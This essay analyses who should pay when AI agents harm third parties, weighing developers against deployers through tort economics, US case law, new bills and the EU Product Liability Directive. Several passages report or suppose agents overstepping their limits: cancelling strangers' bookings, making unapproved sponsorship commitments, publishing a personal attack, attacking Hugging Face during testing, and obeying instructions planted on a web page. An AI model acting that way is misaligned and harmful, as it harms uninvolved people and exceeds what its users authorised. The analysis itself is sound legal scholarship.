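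Looking for one party to prevent the harm makes sense when the parties' precautions duplicate each other. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) restrict the idea to accidents in which either party could take care but only one should. If two barges are about to collide, for instance, only one needs to turn. Precautions for AI agents usually overlap only partly. In the example, the fix costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm on its own, or $2 million once the limits are in place. If the limits already prevented all the harm that the fix prevents, the $1 million would be wasted. The fix is worth making as long as it prevents more than $1 million of harm that the limits miss.

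The number of deployments matters too. With the limits in place, the fix saves $2,000 per deployment, so spending $1 million on it is worthwhile only if the model has more than 500 deployments. It might be reasonable for a developer with a few dozen customers to leave the problem to them, but not for one with a hundred thousand.

Even when both parties should take precautions, getting them to do so is difficult. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa describe a "tragedy of common safety", in which each party pays for its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other, because fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits for both. When neither knows which of them a court will blame, both spend too little on precautions. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a court will make it pay for an incident. Once the deployers have set their limits, the fix would cost the developer $1 million but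 reduce its expected damages by only $800,000 (40% of $2 million), so the developer will not make the fix.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that fines work better in such cases, because a party that skips the precaution owes the fine whether or not an accident follows. But they assume an ideal regulator and strangers who cannot talk to each other beforehand. A developer and its deployers have a contract, in which they could at least settle who takes which precautions.

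A negligence rule could produce the right result if courts knew the figures. With the limits in place, the fix costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of harm. With the fix in place, the limits cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm. Both precautions are worth their cost under the Hand test, so each side would take its own to avoid liability. Third parties would then bear the remaining $2 million of harm, because neither side would have been negligent. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* objects to this outcome. The paper would keep the Hand test for people who dealt voluntarily with whoever injured them, and divide harm to third parties according to how much each side's conduct contributed to it.

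Strict liability would make the companies pay the remaining $2 million, but whether they take precautions would depend on how liability is divided between them. The developer will pay for the fix only if it bears more than half of the harm, and the deployers will set limits only if they bear more than a third. A split of 60% for the developer and 40% for the deployers would meet both conditions. The developer needs the larger share because its precaution is less effective, so the expense is worthwhile only if it bears more of the harm.

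Sometimes no split of the harm leads both the developer and the deployers to take precautions. If the fix cost $1.5 million, the developer would make it only if it bore more than 75% of the harm. That would leave less than 25% for the deployers, who would drop their limits. Both precautions would still be worthwhile, because the total cost with both would be $4.5 million, compared with $5 million with the limits alone. A rule would then have to require at least one of the precautions directly.

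### The case for putting developers first

Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that the developer is generally the cheapest cost avoider. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across all its customers through its prices. AI systems are also complex and opaque, which makes it hard for anyone else to find or repair a defect. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

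Herbosch argues that the more a person can understand about a risk, the more responsibility they should bear, so developers should not have to pay for every harm. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should be liable for the result, and so should someone who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. If developers had to pay in these cases, they might withhold tools that are useful but imperfect.

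In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch applies this to people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. They cannot protect themselves from a system they do not know about, so making them bear the loss achieves nothing. They should be able to claim against both the developer and the deployer. Herbosch rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible and prefers a duty of care that grows with what the deployer knows. For a simple agent whose limits the developer has fully explained, this duty could come close to strict liability.

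Because it is hard to prove that more care would have prevented an incident, Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a patient who lost a chance of recovery gets damages in proportion to that chance. In the $10 million example, if the deployers set their limits and the developer skips the fix, $4 million of harm remains, and the fix would have had a 50% chance of preventing each incident. The developer would pay half of the $4 million, or $2 million, which equals the harm the fix would have prevented.

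The argument is less complete for agents built on other companies' models, because Herbosch, for simplicity, treats everyone higher up the supply chain as one "developer". If a start-up builds a booking agent on Claude and sells it to a clinic, the start-up and Anthropic together count as the developer, and the clinic is the deployer. The argument gives good reasons for making the start-up pay before the clinic, but it does not settle how Anthropic and the start-up should divide the cost. Herbosch expects the same principles to apply between them, which would favour Anthropic paying for flaws in the model and the start-up paying for risks it could understand when it designed the agent.

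The emphasis on knowledge could also lead developers to issue many warnings. Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, argues that the usual negligence analysis encourages parties to choose precautions that shift liability to others. A developer could spend $1 million fixing a flaw or a few thousand dollars on a document describing it. If the document makes deployers responsible, the developer will be tempted to write it instead of fixing the flaw. Herbosch acknowledges that warnings about complex systems cannot fully convey the risks. A court following this approach should therefore ask whether a deployer could do anything useful with a warning, not just whether it received one.

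### The case for putting deployers first

The strongest published argument for starting with deployers comes from research on product liability, not AI. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) asked whether a manufacturer should pay when a customer uses its product and injures a third person. They found that if customers can afford to pay for all the harm they cause, making the manufacturer liable is undesirable. Customers who must pay for that harm already have reason to use the product carefully and to prefer a safer one, and they would have less reason to do so if the manufacturer paid instead.

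Applied to agents, this means that a bank deploying a customer-service agent should pay for the harm the agent does to strangers, and the model's developer should not. The bank decides what the agent may do, how many customers it serves and whether to use it at all. Suppose the agent earns the bank $50,000 a year and causes $80,000 of harm that only switching it off would prevent. The bank can see both figures and the developer can see neither, so a bank that has to pay the $80,000 will switch the agent off without anyone's help. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test also makes the bank liable, since the bank is in the best position to compare costs and benefits.

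The result changes when customers have few assets. If the customers are otherwise alike, Hay and Spier's best rule is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the customer pays first and the manufacturer covers the shortfall. If a start-up with $50,000 owes a third party $200,000, it pays $50,000 and the developer pays the remaining $150,000. The developer then has a reason to make the model safer and to include the expected shortfall in its price.

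Hay and Spier find that residual liability distorts how much of the product people buy if those willing to pay most are also more, or less, likely to cause harm. A developer that expects an average shortfall of $300 a year per deployer, and cannot tell deployers apart, might raise everyone's price by $300. A deployer who gains $200 from using the model for a harmless reminder service would then stop using it, while one who gains $20,000 from using it for a risky trading agent would continue. Residual liability can also distort how safe the manufacturer makes the product.

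Putting deployers first therefore depends on their ability to pay, which insurance might provide, and on their ability to judge how safe a model is. A restaurant chain can see that one agent costs less than another. It probably cannot tell that one of the underlying models is twice as likely to follow instructions on a malicious web page, in which case it cannot choose the safer agent even if it wants to. Herbosch's point about opacity is therefore a serious objection to this approach, especially for small deployers. Large ones can test models or hire someone to do it.

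### Letting responsibility follow the interaction

In June 2026 Yao proposed deciding responsibility from the record of what the person and the agent did together. A person may use AI as a simple tool and control every step, and then the ordinary rules for defective products apply. The person and the agent may instead plan jointly, with the person either setting a goal and leaving the method to the agent or following the agent's advice. The agent may also drift, pursuing an aim nobody gave it.

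To sort a case, Yao would have the court look at the particular harmful step in the logs and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the step within the permissions that the agent had?
- Did the agent do something irreversible, legally significant, outside the user's usual systems or harmful to outsiders without asking first?

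One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which served his goal but which he had not approved. He could not pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Responsibility would fall on whoever let the agent make commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, though Heyneman might share it if he had knowingly authorized the agent to pay.

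Yao compares an agent that drifts to a delivery driver who leaves the route to run a private errand. Traditionally, the employer is not liable for an accident on such an errand. Under Yao's approach, the agent's user would not be liable either, but the developer would be strictly liable for selling a system that could change its aims without checking with anyone.

A case from February 2026 did involve an outsider, a volunteer software maintainer who reported that an agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao would base the operator's share of responsibility on whether the operator had ignored warning signs and how much freedom it had knowingly given the agent. Yao might put most of the responsibility on a developer or deployer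 that had allowed publication without review.

The approach is attractive because it focuses on which precaution was missing in a particular case instead of choosing one type of company in advance. It is less helpful for dividing responsibility between the model's developer and the business that built the agent, because Yao often groups them as "the developer or deployer". The table of precautions can fill some of this gap. The business that built the agent usually controls spending caps and confirmation steps, so it should normally be responsible when they are missing. Responsibility for drift is harder to assign, since drift may come from the model, the instructions around it, or a combination that neither company tested.

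Treating agents like contractors would also reward vague instructions, because a user who specifies every step is responsible for those steps, while one who types "sort this out" may not be. Yao's exception for people who knowingly grant broad authority helps, but most users will say they never thought about how much authority they were granting.

### A model flaw, excessive permissions and a reckless instruction

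A hypothetical start-up sells a booking assistant built on another company's model. In one incident, the model obeys text planted on a restaurant's web page and emails a user's contact list to a stranger. In another, the assistant cancels other people's reservations, using a permission that the start-up gave it but that it did not need. In a third, a user tells the assistant to get a table "whatever it takes", and it books every table in the restaurant under false names.

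| Approach | Model flaw | Excessive permissions | Reckless instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest precaution | Developer's fix, with limits set by the start-up | Start-up removes the permission | User asks for less, or start-up caps the number of bookings |
| Herbosch | Developer | Start-up | User, to the extent that they understood the risk |
| Hay and Spier | Start-up pays first; developer covers the shortfall | Start-up pays first; developer covers the shortfall | User pays first; supplier covers the shortfall |
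| Yao | Developer, if the email had nothing to do with the user's goal | Start-up, for giving the agent the permission | Start-up, for the missing confirmation; user too, if they knowingly gave it free rein |

The case for deployer liability is strongest for permissions, where the approaches agree most. The start-up can remove an unnecessary permission in minutes, while the developer may not know it exists.

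They disagree most about the model flaw. Hay and Spier's rule makes the start-up liable for a flaw it could not have found and cannot repair. That might still work if start-ups could compare models and stop using the unsafe ones, but a new trick can spread within days, long before anyone has changed suppliers. The developer can repair the model once for everybody. The start-up should still bear some liability, because the assistant's permissions determined how much the stranger could steal after using the flaw to take control, and a booking assistant rarely needs to email a user's whole address book.

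The reckless user could have prevented the harm at no cost, so Calabresi's stranger would presumably want to pay that user first. But the start-up has perhaps 10,000 users, and it can be almost certain that some of them will type something foolish. It can limit reservations to two per evening with one line of code, which is less expensive than persuading 10,000 people to choose their words carefully. When some users will predictably make a mistake, the company that designs the product is often the cheapest cost avoider.

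The fitness-class incident in Melbourne involved a little of each failure, although Andrew Bird's instruction was hardly reckless, since he asked a question and the agent treated it as an order. Herbosch would hold the supplier mainly responsible, but would assign Bird more responsibility the better he understood the risk. Bird's job at an AI company suggests that he understood it better than most. Under Hay and Spier's rule, Bird would pay because he could easily afford the value of a place on a waiting list. In Yao's terms, removing the other customer was a connected but unapproved step toward Bird's goal, so responsibility would probably fall on whoever left out the confirmation step.

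A confirmation prompt would have taken Bird only a few seconds. But if OpenClaw were blamed for not making the prompt the default, the victim might find no company with revenue to pay damages, because the software is free. The booking-software company might have prevented the incident even more cheaply by letting customers cancel only their own places. That fix would stop human intruders as well as agents running on any model. If a court treated that company alone as the cheapest cost avoider, however, nobody would have a reason to change an agent that exploits security flaws, and the agent could do the same thing at another gym with different software.

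## Who is legally liable today

Liability gives deployers a reason to be careful only if courts would make them pay for harm. The United States has no general federal law on harm caused by AI agents, so most victims have to sue under state tort law, which courts developed for accidents such as falls and collisions.

For example, suppose the start-up's booking assistant, while looking for a table for a user, uses a permission it did not need and cancels a wedding party's reservation. The restaurant had turned away other guests for that evening and loses $12,000. It takes bookings through a separate website and has no contract with the start-up or with the model's developer.

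### A negligence claim against the start-up

The restaurant would have to prove that the start-up owed it a duty of care, that the start-up breached this duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of this kind.

Duty is usually easy to establish when an agent injures someone, because anyone whose activity creates a risk of physical harm generally owes reasonable care to the people it endangers. The duty is much narrower for financial losses, which is the restaurant's biggest problem.

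Breach depends on what a reasonable start-up would have done. The restaurant has a good case here, since removing the permission would have taken minutes. The start-up might reply that nobody could have predicted what the assistant would do, but Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reject this defence in *Law at the Speed of AI*, because a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about, and published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice. The paper relies mainly on Australian and English cases, but American courts apply a similar rule. A vaguer complaint, such as inadequate testing, would be harder to prove because, as Axios notes, norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging.

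A court can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. Anat Lior gave Axios the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light, where the court may not need to see the underlying data. Traditionally, the accident must be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, and the defendant must have controlled whatever caused it. A booking agent's mistake may meet neither condition, since even well-tested agents make mistakes and the start-up shares control with the developer.

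To prove causation, the restaurant must show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the loss. This is easy to show for the unnecessary permission but hard to show for inadequate testing. If better testing would have caught 40% of such errors, the restaurant recovers nothing under the ordinary rule, because the testing probably would not have prevented its loss. Under the "loss of chance" rule that Herbosch would borrow from medical malpractice, it would recover 40% of its loss, or $4,800. The restaurant would also need the start-up's logs. American courts can order the start-up to hand them over, but usually only after the restaurant has filed a lawsuit that states enough facts to survive an early request to dismiss it.

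### Losses that are only financial

Even with perfect evidence, the restaurant might lose because of the economic-loss rule. Under this rule, people generally cannot recover in negligence for a financial loss unless the defendant also injured them or damaged their property. For example, a gas well near Los Angeles leaked for months from October 2015 and drove thousands of residents from their homes. Nearby businesses that lost customers sued the gas company, but in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that they could not recover their lost income in negligence. The main reason is that financial losses from one accident can spread almost without limit, from a shop to its suppliers and then to their suppliers.

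This matters a great deal for agents, because many handle only information and money. Their typical accidents are cancelled orders, bad trades and lost bookings, which cause no injury or physical damage. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, the victim can at least claim property damage, but courts have disagreed about whether data is property.

The rule has exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's supreme court let a restaurant sue a building contractor whose slow renovation had kept it from doing business. The restaurant's landlord had hired the contractor, but the work was meant to affect that particular restaurant. New Jersey's supreme court went further in 1985 and let an airline sue over a railway accident that had forced it to evacuate its terminal, since the airline belonged to a small, identifiable group that the railway could expect such an accident to harm. The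 restaurant with the cancelled wedding could argue that the assistant acted directly on its bookings, but the florist who lost the wedding's flower order would have a much weaker case.

Victims can also try other kinds of claim. A solar company called Wolf River Electric sued Google for defamation after an AI-written summary in Google's search results wrongly said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River claimed $24 million in lost sales and sought $110 million in damages, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). The economic-loss rule does not apply to defamation, but few agents cause harm by defaming someone. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorised computer access sue if their losses reach $5,000. However, the access has to be intentional, and a court would have to decide whose intention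 counts when an agent breaks in unprompted. The act also expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose 80% of victims notice the harm, 70% of those can identify the deployer, and half of those would win if the loss were physical. Only 28% of victims would recover. If the economic-loss rule also blocks half of the otherwise successful claims, the figure falls to 14%. Both figures are well below 47.5%, the recovery rate below which the business in the earlier clinic agent example stopped taking the better precaution. The percentages are invented, but they show how a deployer can be clearly liable and still expect to pay very little.

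### A product claim against the developer

The restaurant might prefer to sue the developer, which has more money. The natural claim would be product liability, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law defines a product as tangible personal property and includes other things when people buy and use them in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, so the publisher was not liable. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom looks rather like the encyclopedia, but an agent that cancels a reservation looks more like a machine, so courts may be more willing to treat it as a product.

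In May 2025 a federal court in Florida took roughly this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, not the ideas it expressed. She also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the underlying model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

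The component claim matters when an agent is built on another company's model. Under the usual American rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A developer could be liable for a model that obeys instructions planted in a web page, but probably not for a start-up's decision to give that model an unnecessary permission. The rule gives developers another reason not to look closely at their customers' agents, because a developer that corrects a customer's design takes a larger part in the product.

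Once a court accepts that the model is a product, the victim has to show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the producer's own design, such as one badly soldered charger in a batch of 10,000, and the producer is strictly liable for it. Herbosch explains that harmful AI outputs rarely fit this category because they usually come from training, and every copy of the model shares the problem. Courts will therefore usually treat them as design defects. The victim then usually needs expensive experts to show that a safer model was reasonably possible. In California, by contrast, once the victim shows that a design caused the injury, the producer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

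Herbosch would move some cases into the stricter category by treating poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect. This is attractive when a developer used data that was plainly wrong for the purpose, but it would be hard to apply to a general model trained on much of the internet, because nobody can say which text produced a particular mistake.

The economic-loss rule limits product claims too, so the restaurant would gain little by suing the developer. An injured pedestrian would have much better prospects. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed one bystander and badly injured another. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The verdict shows that juries are willing to split the blame between a company and a careless user, but this jury did not have to divide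 responsibility between a developer and a deployer, because Tesla made both the software and the car.

### What Moffatt and Mobley decided

Two cases come up in almost every discussion of liability for AI agents. Neither involved an AI agent in the modern sense, and only one involved someone who had no contract with the business that used the system.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a traveller asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate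 legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected it, and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

*Moffatt* is therefore good evidence that a deployer cannot blame its software for what the software tells customers. It does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia, and it is of limited use to third parties. The traveller was a customer who relied on information the airline gave him, so he could claim for negligent misrepresentation, one of the recognised exceptions to the economic-loss rule. The restaurant in the hypothetical case never relied on anything the start-up said.

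*Mobley v. Workday* deals with outsiders more directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination, and the employers are not defendants.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case against Workday to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a person or company that acts for another. According to the complaint, the employers had delegated to Workday some of their traditional work of rejecting candidates, which made it more than the seller of a neutral tool such as a spreadsheet. The judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants nationwide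 who were 40 or older. Neither order decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday resembles the start-up in the earlier example, and the employers resemble the clinic that buys the start-up's product. The case suggests that a business that builds a decision-making system can be liable, as well as the one that uses it. But Mobley relies on laws against employment discrimination, and the restaurant has no comparable law. Discrimination laws protect job applicants whether or not they have a contract with anybody, and they are not subject to the economic-loss rule.

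Most other pending cases also do not involve a third party suing a deployer. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits in which users or their families blame ChatGPT for deaths and other harms. It also mentions patients who have sued their health insurers over care that AI systems allegedly denied, but those patients are customers of the deployers they are suing. No American court seems to have decided a negligence claim by a third party against a business whose agent ran on another company's language model.

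### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

AB 316 probably changes less than it seems to. The airline's version of the argument had already failed in *Moffatt*, and few lawyers expected an American court to accept it. Defendants may still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The start-up could not defend itself by saying that the assistant decided on its own to cancel the wedding, but it could still argue that it had no way to foresee the cancellation, or that the developer's model was to blame.

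In practice, AB 316 saves victims the time and money of arguing over whether a machine can be to blame. It does not settle whether the start-up or the developer should pay, or how they should share the cost. Nor does it make either of them strictly liable, classify software as a product or abolish the economic-loss rule.

### Whether courts might impose strict liability anyway

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks liability for negligence can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

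Existing law supports this prediction. American courts reserve strict liability mostly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and they consider how common an activity is and how much the community gains from it. Booking tables is neither unusual nor very dangerous. Herbosch also argues for restraint on economic grounds. Early AI systems may lead to later ones that benefit everyone, but today's developers and users capture only part of that benefit, so holding them liable too readily could delay it.

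A comparison with employees suggests that deployers should be liable for an agent's mistakes even when they were careful themselves. An employer must pay for its employees' negligence at work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. If a receptionist carelessly cancels a stranger's appointment, causing an injury, the clinic is liable even if its managers did nothing wrong. If an AI agent replaces the receptionist and makes the same mistake, the victim may have to prove that the managers were careless. It would be strange if the clinic could reduce its liability this way by automating the job. A court could avoid that result by holding the clinic liable if a careful receptionist would not have cancelled the appointment.

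American law traditionally regards only people and organisations as agents and treats a computer program as a tool, which makes it harder to compare AI agents to employees. A court or legislature could treat a program as an agent for the purpose of compensation without giving it any rights. The employee comparison also seems more promising than calling AI agents abnormally dangerous, because it fits ordinary office agents as well as hazardous ones. Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for deployers as an open question and warn that it would discourage businesses from using AI agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure against the liability.

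### Government lawsuits and new bills

State governments can sue without meeting all the requirements of a private negligence claim. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026) reports that fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records. Alabama opened an investigation three weeks later, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws and describes the attack as entirely foreseeable. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI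 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly acknowledged counted as one violation, the penalties would total only about $400,000, although a court might count violations differently. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The case may clarify much about a developer's duties during testing, but no deployer was involved.

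Several proposals in Congress would also focus on developers. The most ambitious liability clause is in the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two Democrats and a Republican sponsor the draft. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and states could adopt stronger protections. One sponsor describes the proposal as a floor rather than a ceiling (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

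The effect on deployers would depend heavily on how "unintended" is interpreted. Neither the developer nor the start-up nor the user intended the model to cancel the wedding. If that makes the cancellation "unintended", the developer would have to pay even though the start-up could have prevented the harm by removing a permission. The start-up would then have less reason to remove it, unless the developer could recover the money from the start-up or suspend its access. Developers would probably respond with tighter controls, which is the opposite of what supporters of deployer liability want. If the clause covers only behaviour that results from the model itself, it would fit much better with the earlier analysis of who can prevent which harms.

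In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a narrower draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft reported in September would create a duty of care for AI companies but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on the Senate draft's wording, those laws might include AB 316.

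Other bills would shield developers. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for very large disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. A developer would qualify only if it had published certain safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published information about how those tools work. Under either bill, many victims would have to seek compensation from the deployer or the professional, who may have far less money than the developer.

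### The European rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles several questions that American courts are still debating. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive. It treats software as a product, including AI software that customers use over the internet. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. That exception might cover a project like OpenClaw, but it would not cover a company that sold a product containing it.

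A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the product might foreseeably be used and whether it can keep learning after its release. A victim does not have to prove that the producer was careless, but does have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive makes this proof easier in two ways:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** If the victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the producer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
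- **Presumptions.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The producer can rebut these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will no doubt try this defence when a model does something new. It should be difficult to use for well-known weaknesses, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page.

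The directive covers many deployers, because a "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or develops it for their own use. The start-up that sells the booking assistant is a manufacturer, and so is a bank that builds a customer-service agent for itself. The model's developer can be liable alongside them as the maker of a defective component. A clinic that only buys and uses the assistant is normally not a manufacturer, so it would be liable only under national law, which usually requires fault.

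The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

| Harm to a third party | US claim against the deployer | US claim against the developer | New EU directive |
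|---|---|---|---|
| Injury after an agent cancels a stranger's medical appointment | Negligence, if the victim can prove a missing precaution | Product claim, if the model itself was defective | Covers it |
| Deletion of a stranger's family photographs | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property | Equally uncertain | Covers it |
| A restaurant's lost income from a cancelled booking | The economic-loss rule usually bars it | The same rule usually bars it | Does not cover it |
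| Biased rejection of a job applicant | Discrimination law, possibly against the software vendor too | Difficult, unless the developer also took part in screening | Does not cover it; other EU laws may |

The restaurant's claim would therefore fail under the directive as well, because the restaurant is a business and its loss is only financial. A European court would have to consider the claim under national law. Some countries are more willing than American states to compensate such losses, so the outcome could depend on the country.

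Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Germany's cabinet, for instance, approved a draft in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims against deployers that are not manufacturers. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, if a victim showed that a business had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the European Parliament declined to challenge this, as Riedenstein reports. Someone harmed by the agent the clinic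 bought therefore still has to prove the clinic's fault, and how that fault caused the harm, under ordinary national rules. The incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. In October, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for proposing a new law.

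## Whether liability on deployers changes what developers do

A start-up that has to pay for its booking assistant's mistakes has good reason to restrict what the assistant can do, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model. When the law puts the loss on the deployer, the developer may have little reason to retrain it. Deployer liability makes models safer only if the deployer's losses affect the developer's profits.

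### Paying for a safer model

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase explained how this could happen through bargaining. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If a fence costs less than the damage, the rancher will put one up when he has to pay for the crops, and the farmer will pay him to put one up when she has to bear the loss. When bargaining costs nothing, the fence goes up either way, and the law determines only who pays for it.

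Suppose a developer could make its model harder to trick by spending $300 per deployer per year, and that this would reduce the harm from each deployer's agent by $500 a year. A deployer that has to pay for the harm would accept a price increase of up to $500, and the developer would make the change for anything over $300. The developer can offer the safer model for $400 more per year and see who buys it, without negotiating with each deployer.

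Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, and much of his article is about the consequences. For deployers to buy safety in this way, several conditions have to hold:

- Deployers expect to pay for most of the harm that their agents cause.
- They can tell a safer model from a riskier one.
- Reaching an agreement costs less than the agreement is worth.
- They can hold the developer to what it promised.

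Deployers often do not expect to pay for most of the harm. If only 28% of victims recover damages, as in the earlier hypothetical figures, the safer model saves a deployer $140 a year, so the deployer will not pay $300 for it. At least 60% of victims would have to recover damages for the safer model to be worth its price to the deployer. Weak liability therefore makes deployers less willing to pay for safer models, as well as less careful themselves.

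Deployers also struggle to judge what they are buying. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) warns British businesses that they may have little or no right to find out how a supplier's AI makes decisions. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that deployers need information from companies further up the supply chain and a way to report problems to whichever supplier can best fix them. A deployer with a 1% chance of an incident each year will wait a century, on average, to see one, so it cannot learn from its own record whether another model would have halved the risk. An insurer with a thousand similar customers might notice the difference within a few years.

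Bargaining is cheap only if the deployer accepts whatever the developer offers. The safer model creates a gain of $200 a year, less than some lawyers charge for an hour. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins says that small and medium-sized firms may lack the power to negotiate their own terms and have to rely on choosing suppliers carefully. Deployers can also free-ride, because an improvement to a shared model helps every customer. The developer's $1 million fix in the earlier example was worth $2,000 to each of a thousand deployers, so no single deployer would have paid for it, and each could hope that the others would. A large bank might be an important enough customer to get what it wants alone.

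### What developers promise now

A developer could also promise to cover some of its customers' losses. It would then have a direct reason to prevent those losses, even if the customers knew nothing about models.

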